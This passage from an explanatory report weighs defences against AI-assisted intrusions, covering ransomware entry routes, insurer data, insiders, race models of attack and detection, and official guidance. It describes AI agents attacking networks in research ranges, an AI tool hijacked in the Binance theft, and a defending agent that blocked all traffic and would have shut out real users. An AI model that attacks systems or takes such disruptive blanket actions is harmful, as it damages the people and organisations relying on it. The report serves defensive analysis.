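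Totals are more informative than shares, and At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) gives both for ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. At-Bay is an American insurer that also sells security services. Attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which give staff an encrypted connection to the company network, in 38% of these attacks in 2023 and 73% in 2025. Email, once a common route, led to none in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the rate of ransomware claims rose from 83 to 99, on a scale where 2021 is 100.

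Multiplying the rates by the shares gives a rough split, assuming that attacks with no known route followed the same pattern as the others. Attacks through VPNs rose from about 32 to 72 on that scale, while attacks by all other routes fell from about 51 to 27. Even if every attack that disappeared from the other routes moved to VPNs, that would explain only about 60% of the increase, so the rest was new. At-Bay attributes much of the surge in late 2025 to one criminal group, Akira, which attacked one maker's devices.

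### What insurers can compare

Insurers have information about similar companies that nobody broke into, which lists of victims lack. They scan their customers from outside and can compare those scans with later claims. Claims Journal (2025) reports that over 65% of businesses applying to the insurer Coalition had at least one login page open to the Internet.

Toomey, an underwriting executive at Coalition, writes in Claims Journal (2026) that businesses with exposed VPN login pages are three to four times as likely to have a cyber incident. Those with exposed remote desktop, which lets someone control an office computer from elsewhere, are three to eight times as likely. PropertyCasualty360's *Email is where most cyber insurance claims originate* (2024) reports an earlier Coalition figure of 2.5 times. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports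 that businesses running a VPN on their own premises are nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud VPN or none.

These ratios suggest that attackers who find no exposed gateway at a company don't always get in another way. If they always did, companies without an exposed gateway would have about as many incidents as the rest. But we can't tell from the ratios whether an attacker who passed over one company gave up or attacked another.

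At-Bay infers that in late 2025 the Akira group chose its victims by looking for SonicWall firewalls and VPN devices, regardless of the company's size or business. In At-Bay's data, 86% of Akira's victims had a SonicWall device. A firm whose device didn't respond to unknown senders might not have been chosen, but Akira would still have had plenty of other firms to attack.

The ratios may exaggerate the effect of exposure because exposed companies differ from others in ways that also affect their risk, a problem known as confounding. For example, companies that leave remote desktop open may also be slower to install updates. Company size matters too. In At-Bay's data, companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million file claims 6.7 times as often as those under $25 million. If half of the exposed companies were in the larger group and half in the smaller, compared with 5% and 95% of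 the others, the exposed companies would file claims about three times as often even if exposure had no effect. Neither Toomey's column nor At-Bay's announcement mentions an adjustment for size.

Insurers also choose their customers. In 2021 Coalition refused to insure companies until they turned off exposed remote desktop. A customer with remote desktop exposed after that had probably reopened it or switched it on later, so it may not be a typical company. Companies with no VPN, or a cloud one, also differ from companies that hide their own, whose VPN can still let in an attacker who has the key.

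Woods and Seymour (2024) reached a similar conclusion to the insurers in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of studies on which security measures work. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing what a company exposes, consistently ranked first, and installing updates quickly ranked second. Both reviewers work for Coalition, which has an interest in the subject. Attack surface management also includes shutting services down, so its ranking doesn't show how well hiding them works.

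A randomized trial would be much better evidence. An insurer could offer free SPA to a random half of its customers with exposed gateways, then compare claims of every kind between the two halves. Counting only break-ins through the gateway would miss any attackers who switched to email or a supplier.

### Stolen credentials

A thief with a password for a hidden gateway still needs the SPA key, but a thief with a password for the firm's email or cloud storage doesn't. Changing machines' addresses might slow a thief who is already inside the network. Farhad and colleagues tried to show this with a stolen-password attack.

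AI makes it easier to trick people out of their passwords. Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 attackers whose accounts Anthropic had acted against. Phishing, or sending deceptive messages, made up 44% of the break-in techniques these attackers used AI for. But phishing started 16% of breaches in both of Verizon's last two annual reports, so AI hadn't produced an obvious surge. Mandiant likewise doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

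AI may change deceptive phone calls more. They were the second most common way attackers got in among Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 11%, while email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. One group called companies' help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for new passwords. A gang needs a fluent, confident speaker for each call, but a model that can hold a conversation could make hundreds of calls at once.

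The best defence is phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey or a hardware security key. When an employee logs in, the website sends a random number, and the employee's device signs it together with the website's address. If the employee is on a fake site, the signature contains the fake address, so the real site rejects it. The secret used for signing never leaves the device and the employee never sees it, so an attacker can't trick them into reading it out over the phone.

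An attacker can still get around this by persuading the help desk to register a new device. The firm needs equally strong checks for people who say they have lost their device, such as calling them back on a known number. The attacker can also steal the token that keeps an employee logged in, so sessions should expire and important actions should require a fresh sign-in.

In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organizations had a cloud administrator account with two-step sign-in turned off. Hiding a gateway at those organizations leaves attackers a much easier way in, because they can sign in to that account with only a password.

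### Suppliers

The invented price of $100,000 for attacking a supplier applies to an attacker who wants only one firm's data. If the supplier has 1,000 customers and the attacker can rob all of them, the cost falls to $100 per customer, plus the work of searching each customer's files. That is far below the $2,000 for the exposed gateway. Hiding the gateway then adds nothing to the attacker's costs, because the gateway wasn't the cheapest route.

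AI makes this calculation more realistic. A small group of people would struggle to search 1,000 companies' files before somebody noticed, but AI agents can search many companies' files at once, as they tried to do with ConnectWise's customers. Attackers did something similar without relying on AI agents when they stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales software Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data out of Salesforce. The attack didn't involve the customers' own servers.

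At-Bay says that 14% of its 2025 claims began with a customer's vendor or client. A customer can limit what a supplier's account may do, so At-Bay is too pessimistic in calling these incidents "virtually impossible to prevent". The architecture firm could let its backup service read only the folders it needs to copy and block it from changing user accounts. It could also give each supplier a separate key that expires, accept the key only from the supplier's known addresses, and set an alarm for unusual downloads.

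These limits reduce what an attacker who breaks into the supplier gets from each customer, but they don't make the supplier harder to break into, and they take continuous work. Verizon found that companies' cloud suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions.

### Insiders

Employees don't need to find a hidden service, because the company gives them the address and a key. Mandiant traced 6% of its 2025 cases to insiders. Most were North Korean IT workers who got remote jobs under false identities. In other cases, criminals bribed employees or contractors for their login details.

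Verizon estimates that North Korean workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities, with each worker using three to five at a time. That suggests 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon warns that the estimate is very uncertain. Most of the activity it found was aimed at earning salaries, and it couldn't confirm suggestions that the workers also let government hackers in.

AI helps with some parts of this route more than others. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare for interviews and to do the jobs they got. A model can also find thousands of employees and write to each one offering a bribe. But it can't remove their fear of prison, and anyone who refuses may report the offer, so willing insiders will probably remain scarcer than stolen passwords.

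Separation of duties limits the harm an insider can do by requiring more than one person to complete a dangerous action. At the architecture firm, one employee might request a copy of the whole archive and another would have to approve it. This fails if the same impostor holds both jobs, or if the second person approves everything without looking. Checking new employees' identities in person helps catch impostors, and cancelling access on the day somebody leaves prevents its later use.

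The Binance theft shows how an attacker can combine people and software already inside its target. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, including through sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance.

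A company's AI tool, like an employee, already has a connection to internal systems and permission to use them, so whoever controls the tool doesn't have to get past a silent port. The same separation of duties can apply to the tool. For example, it might prepare a payment that a person has to approve through a system the tool can't operate.

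## How much delay is enough to matter?

When concealment slows an attack without stopping it, the extra time helps only if the defender uses it to find the attacker and end the attack. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly the defender acts.

### A race between intrusion and detection

Let *a* be the average time an attacker needs to reach the goal, and *d* the average time the defender needs to detect the attack and shut it down. (In the earlier formula for repeated tries, *d* was a probability. Here it is a time.) Assume that both times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long the race has lasted. The attacker then finishes at a rate of 1/*a* and the defender at a rate of 1/*d*. The attacker's chance of finishing first is its share of the combined rate:

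(1/*a*) / (1/*a* + 1/*d*) = *d* / (*a* + *d*)

The table starts with an attack that takes three hours, the upper limit for Storm-0940's fastest intrusions, and a defender who needs six:

| Change | *a* | *d* | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 6 hours | 67% |
| Attack takes twice as long | 6 hours | 6 hours | 50% |
| Attack takes ten times as long | 30 hours | 6 hours | 17% |
| Defender is ten times faster | 3 hours | 36 minutes | 17% |

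Only the ratio of *a* to *d* matters, so slowing the attack tenfold and speeding up the defence tenfold have the same effect.

Many defenders take far longer than six hours to notice an intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. If detection times are exponentially distributed, a median of 14 days implies a mean of about 20 days, or 485 hours. Against a defender that slow, the three-hour attack succeeds 99.4% of the time, and slowing it tenfold only lowers that to 94%. The attack would have to take about 20 days for the odds to be even.

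Mandiant's cases probably make detection look slower than it is at a well-monitored company, because intrusions stopped within minutes rarely need outside investigators. Still, in 48% of the cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else.

### Where the formula fails

The simple formula can understate how much a delay helps the defender. Real attacks consist of several steps, which makes their total length more predictable than an exponential distribution implies. If an attack always takes exactly three hours and detection still takes a random time averaging six hours, the attacker wins 61% of the time. Making the attack twice as long lowers that to 37%, and making it ten times as long lowers it to under 1%.

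It also assumes that detection and response end the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested this by having AI agents attack and defend the same networks. The defending agent had the administrators' passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, Claude Opus 4.6 won in 4 hours 11 minutes with no defender. With the same model defending, the attacker needed 12 hours 9 minutes and controlled 6 machines instead of 11, but it still took over the company's central account system.

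The defender noticed the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address. It also changed the employees' passwords, but not the factory password on the company's monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and read the new passwords in the logs. A smaller model defending the same network noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, but then locked itself out and lost in 4 hours 45 minutes.

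On a second network, the Opus defender detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it in 48. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the blocks but never took control of a machine. Without a defender, taking over this network had taken about 48 hours over five sessions. By the formula, a defender who needs 48 minutes has less than a 2% chance of losing to an attacker who needs 48 hours. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each pairing only once.

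People may take longer to approve a response than software takes to detect the attack. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system whose slowest model read each five-minute slice of logs in under two minutes, and notes that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time. If two of the six hours in the example are spent detecting the attack and four getting permission to act, instant detection lowers the attacker's chance only from 67% to 57%.

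Some attacks move too fast for a person to approve a response. In 400 laboratory runs, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that all four models launched their first exploit after about 30 seconds, though it warns that the figure may not hold for other set-ups. *BlueSTAR* (2026) cites 27 seconds as the fastest time in which a real intruder moved from the first machine to another. Adding a minute of reconnaissance would extend a 30-second window to 90 seconds, but only an automatic defence could respond in that time.

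AI also speeds up defenders. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that language models helped Hugging Face reconstruct its July 2026 breach in hours instead of days. It adds that there is no common measure of attack and defense speed, so nobody can yet say which side has gained more.

### When patience helps the attacker

Continuing to probe helps an AI agent most when its probes don't set off alarms. For example, each probe might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, which concealment cuts to 1 in 10,000. A "risky" probe also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack.

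| Kind of search | Attacker who quits after 1,000 probes | Attacker who never quits |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, no concealment | 63% | 100% |
| Silent, with concealment | 10% | 100% |
| Risky, no concealment | 43% | 50% |
| Risky, with concealment | 6% | 9% |

Concealment helps against a tireless attacker only if probes are risky, as in the earlier formula for repeated tries. With alarms in place, patience adds just three to seven percentage points to the attacker's chance of success.

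An attacker's risk of being detected depends on where it probes. The defender can't see it look up a company in a certificate log or test an exploit on its own copy of the software. Scans from the Internet are so common that they attract little notice. A delay inside the network therefore gives the defender a better chance of detecting the attacker than the same delay outside.

### A thousand targets at once

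An attacker with 1,000 targets can run an agent against each of them at the same time. With the three-hour attack and the six-hour defence, it breaks into 667 of them on average. If every target made the attack take ten times as long, each company would be much safer, but the attacker would still break into 167. If only one company added the delay, the attacker's total would barely change.

Waiting also costs the attacker very little, because the agent uses no tokens while it waits ten minutes for a server to reply. Extra work raises the cost because it uses tokens. At the earlier estimate of $13 to examine a web application, 1,000 targets cost $13,000. If decoys raised that to $130 per target, the same budget would cover only 100 targets. Switching to DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose tokens cost about one seventieth as much, would more than cancel that increase if the model could do the job.

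Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, add cost to the race formula. Their model concerns flaws in AI systems, which attackers and the owner's testers both try to find first. The attacker sees how good the defence is and then decides how much effort to buy. It stays away if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, *μ* the rate at which it repairs a compromised system, *v* the attacker's gain per hour of access, *r* the attacker's rate of success per unit of effort and *c* the cost of that unit.

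In an intrusion, *m* can stand for the rate of detection, and concealment lowers *r*. If the attacker starts with a 67% chance of success, halving *r* lowers it to 53%. The chance would fall to 50% if the attacker didn't put in 12% more effort to compensate. Cutting *r* to a ninth makes the attack not worth starting. But AI lowers *c*, the cost of effort, and if *r* and *c* both fall to a ninth, the chance of success is 67% again.

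Attacking many targets makes an attacker's methods more likely to become known, because only one target has to notice. Even if each company takes 20 days on average to detect an intruder, the first of 1,000 would do so after about 29 minutes, assuming that their detection times are independent. The other 999 benefit only if that company shares a warning they can use. A list of the attacker's addresses wouldn't help much against ARTEX-Harvester, which used a different address for almost every request.

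### The gap before a patch

In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to start exploiting a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant estimates that the average for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning exploitation began a week before the fix came out. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they kept secret for months could pull it down.

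In Verizon's data, owners took a median of 43 days to install the fix for a flaw already under attack. Adding the seven days before the fix is released gives about 50 days in which attackers can use the flaw. The sum is rough because it combines an average from one dataset with a median from another. An owner who installs the fix on the day of release removes 43 of those days, or 86%.

Single-packet authorization (SPA) can cover all 50 days against an outsider without a key. It does more than lengthen *a*, because the outsider can't use the flaw at all. But the owner has to hide the service before attackers start using the flaw. An owner who waits until the day the fix comes out is on average a week late, and an intruder who got in during that week may have left a program that connects outward, which SPA doesn't block.

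The owner should therefore also look for signs of an earlier break-in. Mandiant warns that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, while intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.

Moving the service to an unlisted IPv4 address covers much less of the gap, since ordinary scanners broke into most of Unit 42's deliberately weak honeypots within a day. Farhad and colleagues estimate that changing network paths every 10 seconds adds only minutes, but the owner needs weeks.

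### What official bodies advise

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, list reducing the attack surface as their first practical action against AI attackers. They also warn that breaches will occur and that no single technology is enough. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* calls minimizing Internet-facing systems, especially administrators' login pages and old systems, one of the most effective ways to reduce the exploits aimed at an organization.

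Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has become more urgent over the year. In May 2026 it told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. It advised them to reduce their exposure as quickly as possible and secure their networks from the outer edge inward, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. On December 1, after OpenAI's models had beaten AISI's hardened network, the NCSC published another warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the advice as exposing less to the Internet and installing updates within hours.

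This advice is mostly about limiting who can reach a service. A company can follow it by switching the service off, restricting it to known addresses or putting it behind SPA, but not by giving it a secret address or an unusual port. The agencies base their priorities on judgement and experience, and don't estimate how many more hours or dollars an AI attacker would need if a service were less exposed.

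The NCSC has run trials of decoys with 121 British organizations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the NCSC wants at least 5,000 decoys on the British Internet, 20,000 inside organizations' networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens. The NCSC argues that decoys can slow attackers and make detection more likely. But ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* notes that the trials lacked measures of outcomes, so they don't show how much decoys change the time attackers or defenders spend. The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys can miss attacks or give intruders a way in.

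The Cloud Security Alliance's July 2026 guidance, *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (Mogull, 2026), puts hiding late in the process. It tells companies to work "outside in, key assets first". They should list everything that outsiders can reach, replace equipment that its maker no longer supports, and be able to install fixes on the day of release. They should also close management pages to the Internet and require more than a password to administer the network. Next, they should segment the network so that an intruder in one part can't freely reach the rest. The software-defined perimeter, the approach that includes SPA, is mainly part of the long-term design.

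Mogull argues that barriers make attackers work harder and give defenders time to catch up on updates. He also rejects the idea that an unpatched gateway in a small branch office is safe because no attacker would care about it. The network-equipment maker Cisco sponsored the guidance and sells much of what the guidance recommends, but removing exposed management pages costs little and requires no new product.

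### Hiding compared with other defences

Mandiant's figures on how attackers gained access in its 2025 cases set an upper limit on what each defence could have prevented. This report's author matched the routes to defences below.

| Defence | Routes it could close | Upper limit | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | Exploited flaws (32%) and stolen credentials (9%) | 41% | Public services, cloud logins, stolen keys |
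| Fast patching | Exploited flaws | 32% | Flaws with no fix yet |
| Strong sign-in | Stolen credentials, deceptive phone calls (11%) and email (6%) | 26% | Stolen sessions, help desks, malicious attachments |
| Segmentation | None at first access | 0% | Limits movement after the break-in |

SPA's real share is probably far below 41%, because many of the exploited services have to stay public and many stolen credentials are for cloud accounts. Patching's maximum share is lower, but patching also works on public websites. The table measures coverage, and neither it nor Woods and Seymour's rankings compare defences at equal spending.

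Segmentation works later in the attack, so it looks worthless in the table. Suppose it turns one three-hour stage into two three-hour stages, and the defender still needs six hours on average. The attacker has to win both stages, so its chance of success falls from 67% to 44%. With three stages it falls to 30%. This assumes that each barrier takes separate work to get through. If one stolen password opens them all, the later stages take almost no time.

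The barriers also have to be in the attacker's way. On a 30-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender on one of ten web servers with the same flaw. The attacker used the other nine and captured 18 targets instead of 20. A single defending agent with control of every machine cut the captures to zero for $1.31 in model fees, but it did so by setting the firewalls to refuse all traffic. That would have shut out real users too, which would cost a working company far more than the fee.

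Strong passwords and limits on login attempts worked well in the same experiments. On the second network, a weaker defender mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine, but the attacker still made no progress in over four and a half hours, mainly because it couldn't guess a password.

For the architecture firm, SPA and strong sign-in take similar work to set up, because someone has to configure every employee's devices for either one. SPA protects the file server, while passkeys can also protect email and cloud storage. Segmentation is manageable for a dozen people, but Mogull warns that fine-grained segmentation can take a large company years and disrupt its business if rushed. Once automatic updates are running, they need less attention than any of these. If the staff no longer use the remote login, the firm can switch it off in minutes, which also removes the risk of losing a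 key.
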